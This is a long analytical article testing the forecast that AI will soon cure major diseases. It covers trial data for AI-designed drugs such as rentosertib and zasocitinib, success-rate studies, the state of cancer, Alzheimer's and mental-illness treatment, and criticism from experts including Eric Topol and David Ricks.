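None of the molecules that Claude helped to design has reached patients yet, but drugs designed with older AI systems have. The most advanced are zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is reviewing, and rentosertib, a pill for lung scarring that entered phase 3 in September 2026. By late November, no drug designed with AI had won approval in the United States or Europe, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, an anonymous website that keeps a tally. AI seems to have sped up the early work on rentosertib, but if regulators approve both drugs on schedule, each will have taken about eleven years to develop, which is close to the usual time.

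### How Insilico found rentosertib

Rentosertib is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The standard drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the decline but don't reverse it.

Insilico Medicine, which the computer scientist Alex Zhavoronkov founded in 2014, used two AI programs to develop the drug. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe the work in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. One program, PandaOmics, ranked possible targets by combining measurements from patients' lung tissue with maps of how proteins interact and text from scientific papers, clinical trials and grant applications. The researchers restricted the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that drugs can often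 block, and filtered for novelty. The kinase TNIK ranked first.

Biologists already knew that TNIK was involved in several processes that drive scarring, and cancer researchers had tried to block it, but nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF. PandaOmics therefore found a promising connection among known facts, a kind of discovery Amodei expects AI to make in large numbers. The program's general ability to choose targets is harder to judge. Insilico tested its method by training models on older data and checking whether they could predict which targets drug companies would take up later, but many targets that interest drug companies turn out to be useless.

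The other program, Chemistry42, designed the molecule. Researchers gave it the known structure of TNIK, chose the pocket the drug should fit into and specified some of the contacts the drug should make there. The best early designs bound tightly to TNIK, but liver enzymes broke them down too quickly and they dissolved poorly. Further rounds of design and testing produced rentosertib. People made important choices throughout, but AI contributed more to rentosertib than to any other drug this far along in development.

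The project took about 18 months to go from the search for a target to a molecule ready for the last preclinical tests. Tests in people began about 30 months after the project started, according to *AI Meets IPF*, an article by Insilico scientists. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that its projects reach a candidate molecule in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for traditional methods, and that its chemists make only 60 to 200 molecules per project. Even if accurate, the company's own figures suggest that early discovery went two or three times as fast as usual, rather than ten times as fast.

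### The phase 2a results

After testing rentosertib's safety in healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a phase 2a trial at 22 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug.

The trial's main purpose was to check safety. Insilico Medicine (2025) reports that side effects were about equally common in every group, including the placebo group, that most were mild or moderate, and that all went away when patients stopped treatment. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* (Novara, Chirulli and colleagues, 2026) lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among the side effects.

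The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. The 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20.3. Untreated IPF patients typically lose around 200 millilitres a year, so a real gain of that size would be remarkable.

With so few patients, though, the gain may not be real. The 95% confidence interval is 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the high-dose group and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo group. A rough calculation from these figures gives a difference of 119 millilitres between the groups, with an interval from about −11 to 248. Since that interval includes zero, chance could explain the whole difference.

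The measurements were also noisy. In two patients, one of them on placebo, the reading at the start of treatment differed from the one at screening by more than 600 millilitres. An error of that size in one of 17 patients would change the group's average by 35 millilitres, more than the decline in the placebo group. The researchers repeated the analysis without those two patients.

Blood tests give some reason to think the drug works. Levels of COL1A1, a protein involved in making scar tissue, fell most in patients on the highest once-daily dose, and tended to fall further in patients whose breathing improved. But this was an exploratory analysis of many proteins, and some would probably show a pattern like this by chance.

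Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist not involved in the trial, told Saintsing in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* that rentosertib seemed to add nothing for patients already taking nintedanib or pirfenidone. Those drugs will soon be cheaper as their patents expire, so a new one that can't improve on them might struggle to sell. Insilico's scientists, however, report that high-dose patients improved on average whether or not they took a standard drug. About half of them did, which leaves roughly nine people in each group, far too few to settle the matter.

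Cruwys also pointed out that Insilico relied on much the same data and preclinical models as the rest of the industry, whose IPF drugs have mostly failed in later trials. He was cautiously optimistic about TNIK as a target, but less sure that rentosertib was the right molecule.

### Four more years of testing

Insilico's phase 3 trial should give a much clearer answer. It will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients, each treated for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose on 9 September 2026. Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* that the company hopes for approval about four years later.

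| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First patient treated | September 2026 | |
| Last patient enrolled | November 2028 | 26 months |
| First results | December 2029 | 13 months |
| Application for approval | March 2030 | 3 months |
| Approval | September 2030 | 6 months |

Finding patients will take more than half of the four years. In phase 2a, 22 sites enrolled 71 people in nine months. If the 50 or so sites planned for phase 3 each recruited as quickly as those in phase 2a, they would need about 18 months instead of 26. AI might help save those eight months, but every patient would still need a year of treatment.

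Zhavoronkov told reporters in July that AI greatly speeds up the work until there is a candidate molecule, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". For his own drug, Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so approval in September 2030 would come almost eleven years later. Work before the first tests in people took about two and a half of those years, compared with five in the earlier example of a typical drug. But trials and review would have taken more than eight, including two years between the end of phase 2a and the start of phase 3. The whole process would be only about 1.1 times as fast as in that example, where it took twelve years.

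### How much other drugs owe to AI

Companies use phrases such as "designed with AI" for very different kinds of work, as four drugs they have tested in patients show.

| Drug and company | Disease | Source of the target | Source of the molecule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, Insilico | Lung scarring | AI ranked it first | Generative AI | In phase 3 |
| Garutadustat, Insilico | Ulcerative colitis | Already known | Generative AI | In phase 2a |
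| Zasocitinib, Takeda | Psoriasis | Already known | Physics-based simulation and machine learning | Under FDA review |
| REC-994, Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | None needed | Existing chemical, found by analysing images of cells | Abandoned after phase 2 |

Zasocitinib has the best results so far. The biotechnology company Nimbus designed it, and the Japanese drug maker Takeda later bought it for about $4 billion. The drug blocks TYK2, an enzyme that helps drive inflammation. Bristol Myers Squibb already sells Sotyktu, a pill that blocks the same enzyme. Gardner (2026) reported in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that after 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu.

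Those figures come from Stein Gold (2026), *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (deucravacitinib is the chemical name of Sotyktu). Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the advantage to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2 and how long it suppresses a related immune signal. If she is right, patients are benefiting from the molecule's design, which is the part computers helped with.

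It is debatable whether that help counts as AI. Nimbus relied heavily on physics-based simulations of how strongly a molecule will bind to its target, with machine learning alongside, so AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* treats the label as disputed. Takeda's application rests on phase 3 trials in nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026), and the FDA has given it a priority review. In *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), pharmaphorum expects a decision in mid-March 2027. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, newspapers will probably call it the first approved AI drug. Approval would be good evidence that computation can produce a better pill, but poor evidence about speed, because the modelling behind the drug dates from around 2016.

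The drug REC-994 had promising early results that later faded. Recursion, an AI drug company in Salt Lake City, tested it against cerebral cavernous malformation, a condition in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. Chris Gibson, later Recursion's chief executive, and his colleagues at the University of Utah had picked out the drug, a known chemical, by using software to compare images of diseased cells treated with different compounds. AI had helped to find a new use for the chemical but had not designed it.

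In February 2025 Recursion (2025) reported "promising signals" after 12 months of a phase 2 trial. Patients on the higher dose had smaller lesions and better everyday functioning than those on placebo. Three months later the company stopped developing the drug. Alliance to Cure's *Recursion's REC-994* (2025), a statement on a patient group's website, explains that the trends did not last as the trial continued. Patients who switched from placebo to the higher dose didn't improve either. Global Genes reports that these patients did no better than people whose disease takes its natural course.

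The REC-994 trial had 62 participants, according to Alliance to Cure's *REC-994 Assets Transferred*, and the early signs of benefit came after a year of treatment. Rentosertib's encouraging results come from a trial of similar size that lasted only 12 weeks. Larger trials may confirm them, but REC-994 is a good reason to wait for phase 3 before believing them.

Other programmes have failed for other reasons. IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger, which supplied the software Nimbus used to design zasocitinib, halted its leukaemia drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two patients died of treatment-related causes. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, the British company Exscientia stopped work on a cancer drug after a competitor's data suggested that blocking the drug's target did little good.

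AI has had one clear success with an old drug. In February 2020 researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis pill already on sale, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Trials showed it saved lives, and the FDA approved that use in May 2022. This took just over two years because, unlike a newly designed molecule, the pill was already being manufactured and doctors knew how safe it was.

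### Success rates

Individual drugs can't show whether AI improves the odds, since most drugs fail however researchers find them. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group made the best-known early attempt to measure this. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports their finding that 75 AI-derived drugs had entered trials since 2015 and that 67 were still in trials in 2023, mostly in phases 1 and 2. *Redefining drug discovery* notes that 21 of the 24 drugs that had finished phase 1 succeeded. That is 88%, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%.

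In phase 2 the success rate was only about 40%. Jayatunga and colleagues thought this matched the historical industry average, while the research firm PitchBook compared it with a current average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. The 40% figure comes from only ten completed trials, four of them successful, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

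The number of drugs in trials has grown since then. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* counts 117 candidates from 63 companies that had entered human trials by July 2025. The best update on success rates is the IQVIA Institute's comparison of small companies, mentioned earlier, in which AI-enabled drugs did better than others only in phase 1. Roland puts the AI group's phase 1 success rate at 75% over the latest three years. Too few of the group's drugs had completed phase 3 for analysis.

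IQVIA checked that each drug had involved AI, so its sample is small but more trustworthy than a list of companies' own claims. The AI group's phase 1 success rate is lower than in the 2024 analysis, but this may not be a real decline because the two studies chose their drugs differently. Both found that the AI group had an advantage in phase 1 but not in phase 2.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. AI has become good at designing molecules with drug-like properties, which are mostly what phase 1 tests. Success in phase 2 depends more on whether acting on the drug's target helps patients, and predicting that requires understanding the disease. Exscientia's cancer drug fits this explanation because the problem seems to have been its target.

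Andreas Bender, a specialist in computational drug discovery, and his colleagues offer an explanation for the phase 1 results that gives AI less credit. They note that most AI-derived drugs use familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Roland's breakdown partly supports this, because the largest group of drugs in IQVIA's analysis were molecules designed with AI, typically for targets that scientists already knew. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing AI-designed drugs with conventional ones aimed at equally familiar targets.

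At the industry success rates given earlier, about 6.7% of drugs that enter trials win approval. If the phase 1 advantage is real, and AI raised phase 1 success from 47% to 75% but changed nothing else, that share would rise to 10.6%, or about 1.6 times as many approvals from the same number of starts. That would be a worthwhile gain, but companies would still have to test about seven drugs in phase 2 for each approval, as they do now. ProMarket reports that Boston Consulting Group also judged the overall benefit positive but modest.

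Roland adds that the industry's overall success rates did not change in 2025. In September 2026, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) published an Axios article titled *AI is not yet driving drug development*.

### When trials will reflect today's AI

A modest improvement in the phase 2 success rate would be hard to detect. If the normal rate is 28% and AI raised it to 40%, analysts would need results for about 115 drugs to have an 80% chance of telling the improvement from luck. If AI doubled the rate to 56%, a little over 20 drugs would be enough. The ordinary phase 2 results so far are decent evidence against a very large improvement from the AI of several years ago, but they can't rule out a smaller one.

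These trials provide much less evidence about the AI of 2026. Insilico chose TNIK almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, and the modelling for zasocitinib is even older. Most of the other drugs with phase 2 results also began with systems far weaker than today's. Even Isomorphic Labs, the company that Google DeepMind set up to turn AlphaFold into medicines, had not given a drug to anyone by November 2026, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*. It had raised $2.1 billion in May and was aiming for its first human test by the end of the year.

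Rentosertib took a little under five years to go from the choice of a target to the end of phase 2a. A company that chose a target in December 2026 and worked at the same pace would finish phase 2a around mid-2031. Better AI may shorten the early part, and some projects using recent models are already under way, so a few results should come sooner. But a cure would probably have to show effects in patients by about 2032 to meet Amodei's 2036 deadline, which leaves time for only one attempt at rentosertib's pace.

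## How far cancer, Alzheimer's disease and mental illness are from a cure

If AI brings many new drugs in the early 2030s, their effect will depend on how far medicine still is from curing each disease. The US death rate from cancer has fallen by a third since 1991, and many people now survive cancers that used to kill within months. No treatment stops Alzheimer's disease, and the best drugs slow it by a little under 30%. Psychiatrists can help many patients with depression or schizophrenia, but they don't fully understand what causes either illness, and neither has clearly become rarer.

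### Cancer

Cancer begins when a cell picks up genetic changes that let it multiply out of control and spread. Smoking, sunlight, some viruses, inherited mutations and chance errors in copying DNA can all contribute. The changes that matter differ between organs and often between patients. Transformer counts more than 200 diseases as "cancer", and a drug that works against one of them often does nothing for the rest.

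The US cancer death rate fell 34% between its peak in 1991 and 2023, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026). Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer statistics, 2026*, attribute most of this decline to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. They still expect about 626,000 Americans to die of cancer in 2026. The rate of new cases is rising for several common types, including breast and prostate cancer.

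Survival has improved too. Of Americans diagnosed with cancer between 2015 and 2021, 70% lived at least five more years, after allowing for deaths from other causes, up from 63% in the mid-1990s. For cancers that had already spread to distant parts of the body, five-year survival rose from 17% to 35%.

Five-year survival rates can overstate progress against cancer. Suppose a man will die of prostate cancer at 75 whatever his doctors do. If they find the tumour when he is 72, he dies within five years of diagnosis, but if a screening test finds it at 68, he counts as a five-year survivor even though he dies on the same day. Death rates don't have this problem, so they better measure how close cancer is to disappearing.

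Melanoma, a skin cancer, is one of the great successes of cancer treatment. Five-year survival after it has spread rose from 16% to 35%, largely because of drugs called checkpoint inhibitors. Tumours often survive by activating molecular "brakes" on immune cells, and these drugs release the brakes. Most people whose melanoma had spread used to die within a year, but in the longest-running trial of two such drugs together, 43% of patients were alive after ten years. Some of the survivors are probably cured. James Allison's laboratory showed in 1996 that releasing one of the brakes could make tumours disappear in mice, but the first checkpoint inhibitor did not reach the market until 2011.

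Progress against pancreatic cancer has been much slower. In the canton of Zurich, the overall death rate from the disease stayed about the same from 1981 to 2021, according to *Trends in Pancreatic Cancer Incidence, Mortality and Net Survival*. *Cancer mortality predictions for 2026 in selected Asian countries and Australia* forecasts generally favourable trends for the other major cancers it covers, but not for pancreatic cancer. The disease causes few early symptoms, so about 80% of patients are diagnosed after the tumour has grown into nearby tissue or spread further. Once it has spread to distant organs, only about 3% of American patients live another five years.

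Biologists have known since the 1980s that most pancreatic tumours carry a mutation in KRAS, a gene that makes one of the RAS family of growth-signalling proteins. They could not find a good way to block the protein because its smooth surface gives a drug little to hold. The American Cancer Society's *Daraxonrasib Shows Promise as a Treatment for Pancreatic Cancer* explains how a new pill gets round this problem. Daraxonrasib first attaches to a helper protein already in cells, and together they can grip RAS and stop it from sending growth signals.

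The trial results received a standing ovation at a cancer conference in 2026. The researchers compared daraxonrasib with chemotherapy in 500 people whose pancreatic cancer had spread and who had tried one course of chemotherapy. Dana-Farber's *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Metastatic Pancreatic Cancer Following Landmark Clinical Trial* gives a median survival of 13.2 months on daraxonrasib and 6.7 months on chemotherapy. The FDA accepted the application on 22 July and approved the drug five weeks later, on 26 August.

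This case partly supports Amodei. For more than thirty years, researchers knew what they wanted to block but lacked a molecule that could do it. AI is getting good at this kind of problem. But the patients gained about six and a half months. Half of those on daraxonrasib got worse or died within 7.2 months, and only about a third saw their tumours shrink substantially.

Pancreatic cancer also shows how hard the 95% cut in Amodei's essay would be to achieve. In the United States, it would leave about 31,000 cancer deaths a year. The most common form of pancreatic cancer alone kills more than 50,000 people a year, so curing every other cancer without further progress on this one would still miss the target.

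### A century of progress against cancer, and why the sum is shaky

Amodei's figure for the fall in cancer deaths, about 2% a year, is higher than the average since 1991. A 34% fall leaves 66% of the original rate after 32 years, so:

- yearly change: 0.66^(1/32) ≈ 0.987, a fall of about 1.3% a year;
- after a century: 0.987^100 ≈ 0.27, a fall of about 73%.

At that pace, 27 of every hundred deaths would remain after a hundred years of progress, about twice as many as at 2% a year. With today's population, that means about 170,000 American deaths a year instead of 626,000. A 95% cut would take around 230 years, or 23 years even with a perfect tenfold speed-up.

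This estimate is a weak guide to what will happen. It depends heavily on the starting year, because the US death rate had risen for much of the twentieth century as the effects of smoking built up. Anyone who extended the trend in 1991 would have predicted a further rise. Some of the fall since then came from people giving up cigarettes. Better drug discovery wouldn't speed that up, and a country can't repeat it once hardly anyone smokes.

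Trends also change without much warning. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* compares US death rates in two periods, 1999 to 2011 and 2012 to 2024. Among men, the yearly fall in deaths from ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries starve the heart of blood, slowed from 4.4% to 2.0%. The yearly fall in lung cancer deaths sped up from 2.3% to 4.4%. If the earlier trends had continued for another 12 years, heart disease deaths would have fallen by 42% and lung cancer deaths by 25%. Instead, heart disease deaths fell by about 21% and lung cancer deaths by about 42%.

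A great discovery could beat the trend, but if the remaining cancers are mostly like pancreatic cancer, even 73% could be too optimistic.

### Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's is the most common form of dementia in older people. Two proteins build up in the brain, amyloid in clumps between nerve cells and tau in tangles inside them, and the cells gradually die. Patients lose their memory first and later the ability to look after themselves. More than 7 million Americans have the disease, and Science News' *GLP-1 drugs failed to slow Alzheimer’s in two big clinical trials* reports that the number could nearly double by 2050.

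Amyloid can probably start Alzheimer's disease, because people who inherit certain mutations that affect amyloid usually fall ill in their forties or fifties. But many old people have amyloid in their brains and no symptoms, and the amount of tau matches the damage more closely than the amount of amyloid does. Researchers still disagree about how one leads to the other.

An older person's risk of dementia has fallen, though the total number of cases doesn't show this because populations are ageing. Frank Wolters and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that the rate of new cases at a given age had dropped by about 13% a decade in Europe and the United States. No drug caused the drop, which is most likely due to better education and healthier hearts.

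Lecanemab and donanemab, two antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain, were the first drugs to slow Alzheimer's convincingly. Researchers usually measure decline on a scale from 0 to 18, where higher scores are worse, that covers abilities including memory, judgement and personal care. The table gives the average worsening on that scale in four large trials, all in people with early Alzheimer's.

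| Drug | People in trial | Length | Worsening on drug | Worsening on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab | 1,795 | 18 months | 1.21 points | 1.66 points |
| Donanemab | 1,736 | 76 weeks | 1.72 points | 2.42 points |
| Semaglutide (first trial) | 1,855 | 2 years | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Semaglutide (second trial) | 1,953 | 2 years | 2.2 points | 2.1 points |

Lecanemab slowed decline by 27% and donanemab by 29%. Physician's Weekly's *Lecanemab may slow decline of cognition and function in AD* reports that patients on lecanemab took 25.5 months to worsen as much as the placebo group did in 18. A family may greatly value that delay of seven and a half months, but the patient keeps declining.

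Both drugs can make the brain swell or bleed. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, by van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues, reports swelling in 12.6% of patients on lecanemab. In the donanemab trial, 24% of patients on the drug had swelling, compared with about 2% on placebo. Three-quarters of those cases showed up only on scans, but investigators attributed three deaths to donanemab.

Experts disagree about whether the benefit is large enough to matter. Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, a review of 17 trials from April 2026, calls the effect on thinking and memory "trivial" and recommends research on other mechanisms. Critics attacked its methods, as Hoffman reports in *Cochrane finds Alzheimer’s drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review*. The review averages the two newer drugs with older antibodies that had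 already failed, such as solanezumab, which could make the newer drugs look worse than they are. But the newer drugs' own trials show how far away a cure is. Donanemab removed more than 80% of the amyloid in patients' brains on average, yet they still declined at about 70% of the usual speed. So a fall in amyloid on a brain scan isn't a reliable enough early sign of benefit to shorten trials.

Semaglutide, the drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, disappointed for a different reason. Animal studies and the health records of people with diabetes or obesity had suggested that drugs of this type lowered the risk of dementia. *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)* (2026) reports two trials of this idea in 3,808 people who already had early Alzheimer's. The drug made no detectable difference, and its maker, Novo Nordisk, ended both trials after the results came in at the end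 of 2025. An AI system searching for new uses for old drugs would probably have recommended semaglutide too, because the evidence before the trials looked good.

Drugs aimed at tau may do better. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports on diranersen, an injection given twice a year that reduces tau. After 96 weeks, patients on one dose level had declined 38% less than those who started on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points. This benefit is larger than either antibody's but much less certain. The trial missed its main goal. By 96 weeks, everyone knew who was getting the drug, and some of the placebo group had received a dose of it. Higher doses also worked less well than the lower one, which is odd if the drug works as intended. In *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026), pharmaphorum expects a phase 3 trial to start in 2027.

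Alzheimer's may be easier to prevent than to treat, since amyloid starts to build up 15 years or more before symptoms. Eli Lilly is testing donanemab in people who have amyloid but no symptoms. According to *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, the trial began in August 2021, with a target of about 3,000 people, and should have its main results in November 2027. It takes this long because the researchers have to wait for enough participants to decline.

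A trial of the same length that started today would finish in early 2033, and it would have to test a drug that had already passed its early tests. For Alzheimer's to be a relic by 2036, that drug would have to work almost perfectly, and doctors would have to find and treat a huge number of people who feel healthy. People who already have dementia would need a different treatment.

### Mental illness

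Mental illness includes conditions as different as anxiety, addiction and schizophrenia. More than a billion people have a mental illness, according to the World Health Organization. Doctors diagnose nearly all of these conditions from what patients say and do, since no blood test or brain scan can confirm depression the way a biopsy confirms cancer.

By the standard American criteria, a person has major depression if they have had at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks, including either low mood or a loss of interest in things. This rule allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and two patients with the same diagnosis may share only one. Some patients with the diagnosis may have biologically different illnesses. If so, a drug that works very well for a fifth of patients would look mediocre in a trial that included all of them, and researchers could abandon it without learning whom it helped.

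The causes of mental illness are partly genetic. Geneticists have linked hundreds of regions of the genome to schizophrenia, most of which change the risk only slightly. Childhood abuse, poverty, bereavement and isolation also raise the risk of many mental illnesses. Nobody has found a single faulty protein behind most cases of depression or schizophrenia, so drug designers have no obvious target like RAS in cancer.

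Existing treatments help many people. In STAR*D, a large American study published in 2006, about 37% of patients with depression recovered almost completely on their first antidepressant. Those who didn't could try up to three more treatments, with success rates of 31%, 14% and 13%. Together, the four rounds of treatment would have brought 67% of patients to near-complete recovery if nobody had dropped out, but many did. A 2023 reanalysis that followed the study's original plan more closely put the total at 35%. STAR*D also had no placebo group, and some of these patients would have recovered anyway.

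Treatment for depression has become far more common in rich countries since the 1980s, but depression doesn't seem to have become less common. The US suicide rate rose by about a third between 1999 and 2018. The rise doesn't mean that treatment fails, since guns, drugs and the economy also affect suicide, but it makes it hard to find a downward trend that AI could speed up.

The most important recent advance is Cobenfy, a new kind of drug for schizophrenia that the FDA approved in September 2024. Since the 1950s, almost every antipsychotic has worked mainly by blocking dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Cobenfy acts on muscarinic receptors instead. In one five-week trial of 252 people, symptom scores fell by 21.2 points on Cobenfy and 11.6 on placebo, on a scale from 30 to 210. The drug also seems to avoid the weight gain and stiffness that lead many people to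 stop taking older drugs. But patients in the trial still had considerable symptoms on average, and in another trial in 2025, adding Cobenfy to older antipsychotics showed no clear benefit.

Cobenfy's history fits Amodei's argument well. In the 1990s, researchers tested its main ingredient, xanomeline, for Alzheimer's and noticed that it reduced hallucinations and delusions. They gave up on it because it caused so much nausea and vomiting. Researchers later solved this by combining it with trospium, an old bladder drug that blocks the same receptors in the rest of the body but barely enters the brain. Both drugs existed for years before anybody tried them together for schizophrenia. An AI that had read the literature might well have suggested the combination sooner.

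Better drugs would leave the social causes of mental illness in place. In a 2020 review of the evidence on poverty and mental health, Matthew Ridley and his colleagues found that the poorest people in a country are typically 1.5 to 3 times as likely as the richest to have depression or anxiety. They also found that giving poor people money improves their mental health. A pill might help someone cope with debt or a violent partner, but it won't remove either, and the illness may return. To end mental illness by 2036, scientists would have to discover what most of these conditions are, find treatments that work for nearly everyone, and prevent new cases in people whose lives are still hard.

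### Heart disease and the treatments people already have

Heart disease is the world's leading cause of death, although doctors know a lot about how to prevent and treat it. Smoking, high blood pressure and high cholesterol cause much of it, and cheap pills control the last two well. Yet only about one in five adults with high blood pressure has it under control, according to the World Health Organization. Many don't know they have it, and others can't get the pills or stop taking them because they feel fine. New drugs would help some patients, but most of the quickest gains would come from wider use of existing ones.

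Cervical cancer is the cancer that medicine is closest to eliminating, because a virus causes almost all cases and a vaccine against it has been on sale since 2006. In Scotland, researchers found no cases among women who had been fully vaccinated at 12 or 13. Worldwide, the disease still killed about 350,000 women in 2022, most of them in poorer countries. Even if every girl had received the vaccine in 2006, many women would still be dying of cervical cancer, because the vaccine does little for those already infected and the cancer can take twenty years to develop.

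Only about 9% of people with major depression worldwide receive minimally adequate treatment. Rich countries have gaps in care as well. The American Cancer Society reports that Native Americans die of kidney, liver, stomach and cervical cancer at about twice the rate of White Americans, and attributes much of the persistent racial inequality to poverty and lack of access to good care.

AI could help here too, for instance by reading scans where there are no specialists or reminding patients to take their pills. But these uses are different from discovering drugs, and they depend on clinics and money that many countries don't have.

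### Where faster discovery would help most

Cancer would probably gain the most from faster discovery alone. Biologists already know many of the faulty proteins they need to block, and trials in advanced cancer can produce results fairly quickly because patients have so little time without a better drug. The difficulty is that cancer requires many separate discoveries, which suits AI that can work on hundreds of them in parallel. A large fall in deaths by 2036 is conceivable, though a 95% fall is very unlikely.

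Alzheimer's comes second. It has no good treatment that could be used more widely, so nearly all progress against the disease itself has to come from new discoveries. Over thirty years, those discoveries might help more here than anywhere else. Because trials are slow, the benefit by 2036 will probably be limited to better ways of delaying the disease.

Mental illness comes third, with more uncertainty than the other two. A trial of a new antipsychotic can take as little as five weeks, so a breakthrough could reach patients quickly. But researchers would first have to work out what they are treating, and much of the suffering comes from circumstances or lack of care.

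Even if drug discovery stopped tomorrow, doctors could prevent millions of deaths from heart disease over the next decade by getting blood-pressure pills and statins to the people who need them.

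## How scientists and commentators responded

Most experts who responded publicly to Amodei were reacting to the roadshow film of 10 November, not the Nasdaq speech nine days later. They thought it impossible or unlikely that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be gone within ten years. But several also expect AI to speed up medical research, so their criticism counts heavily against the claim that these diseases will be cured in that time, and much less against the claim that a century of medical progress could happen in ten years.

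### What the critics were answering

Many people saw the forecast in a short clip on X. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, reproduces the clip and a dozen replies from the first two days. The clip had 2.45 million views by then, and the person who posted it wrote that the four diseases "will be cured in less than 10 years". Amodei's own phrase, "relics of the past", was vaguer. The cardiologist Eric Topol was among those who replied to that post. David Ricks, chief executive of the drug maker Eli Lilly, replied instead to the medical journalist Meg Tirrell, who had quoted Amodei's sentence correctly and asked "bio folks" for their opinion. Both men rejected the timeline, so the loose paraphrase doesn't explain the criticism.

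Redacción Médica's *Amodei (Anthropic) promete que la IA curará el cáncer* (2026), a Spanish medical news report from 12 November, sums up the scientific community's response with the mocking phrase "señora, suélteme el brazo" (roughly, "madam, let go of my arm").

Few scientists seem to have responded to the speech. Reporters had a record share sale to cover that day, and the statement that AI "could" speed up research gives a doctor less to object to. Singh made one of the few comments on the medical passage itself, saying that three or four years is quick for a scientist but can be too slow for a family. The next day CBS News presented cures mainly as Anthropic's plan for sustaining its growth and turning a profit. Most of what experts have said about the compression claim came in passing, while they were attacking the cure claim.

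### The ten-year deadline

Topol's criticism is awkward for Amodei because Topol is so hopeful about AI. Scientific American's *Eric Topol* identifies him as executive vice president of Scripps Research, a large non-profit biomedical institute. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*, published in August, describes him as a self-declared "superfan" of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Yet Topol called curing all these diseases in ten years "impossible", though he wished it would come true.

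In an essay from earlier in the year, Topol (2026) expects AI to bring "profound improvements" through more accurate diagnosis, better relationships between doctors and patients, and prevention. None of these depends mainly on new drugs, so his optimism about AI in medicine does not imply that he expects cures soon.

Ricks wrote that the outcome would be amazing but was "not likely". He thinks biology is still mostly unmapped and that randomised trials in people will take the most time. His training is in business, but he runs Lilly, which has taken many drugs through trials, including the Alzheimer's antibody donanemab. Lilly would lose sales if a newcomer cured Alzheimer's, but it would gain if AI made its own research cheaper. It has invested heavily in using AI for research, including in a joint laboratory with the chipmaker Nvidia.

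Ricks had been harsher in March. Angelo (2026), in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*, reports that he found AI "not particularly good" at solving problems in biology or chemistry. He expected more from narrow models that each predict one kind of thing, as AlphaFold does, because biology follows less consistent rules than human language. He described researchers as "sort of like a toddler in the language of biology". In Anthropic's protein study, published five months later, Claude got its results by running specialist programs, which suggests that general and narrow models work well together.

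Karl Lauterbach, a doctor, epidemiologist and former German health minister, also used the word "impossible" about cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness. Constantin adds that Business Insider had gathered similar objections from doctors and a biotech executive by 11 November.

Two of the replies to Tirrell came from people who work in biotech. Rod Wong, a doctor and biotech investor, called himself an "AI bull" but asked someone to send Amodei a chart of how drug development works. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a company developing targeted cancer drugs, pointed out that a drug entering trials today reaches patients in the 2030s.

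| Critic | On cures in less than ten years | On what to expect instead |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Topol, cardiologist | Impossible | Large improvements in health from AI |
| David Ricks, Eli Lilly | Not likely | Steady, incremental progress with AI |
| Rod Wong, biotech investor | Developers can't skip the necessary steps | Much shorter timelines with AI |
| Nicolas Kirchuk, cancer drug developer | Very hard | Advanced cancer as a chronic disease |

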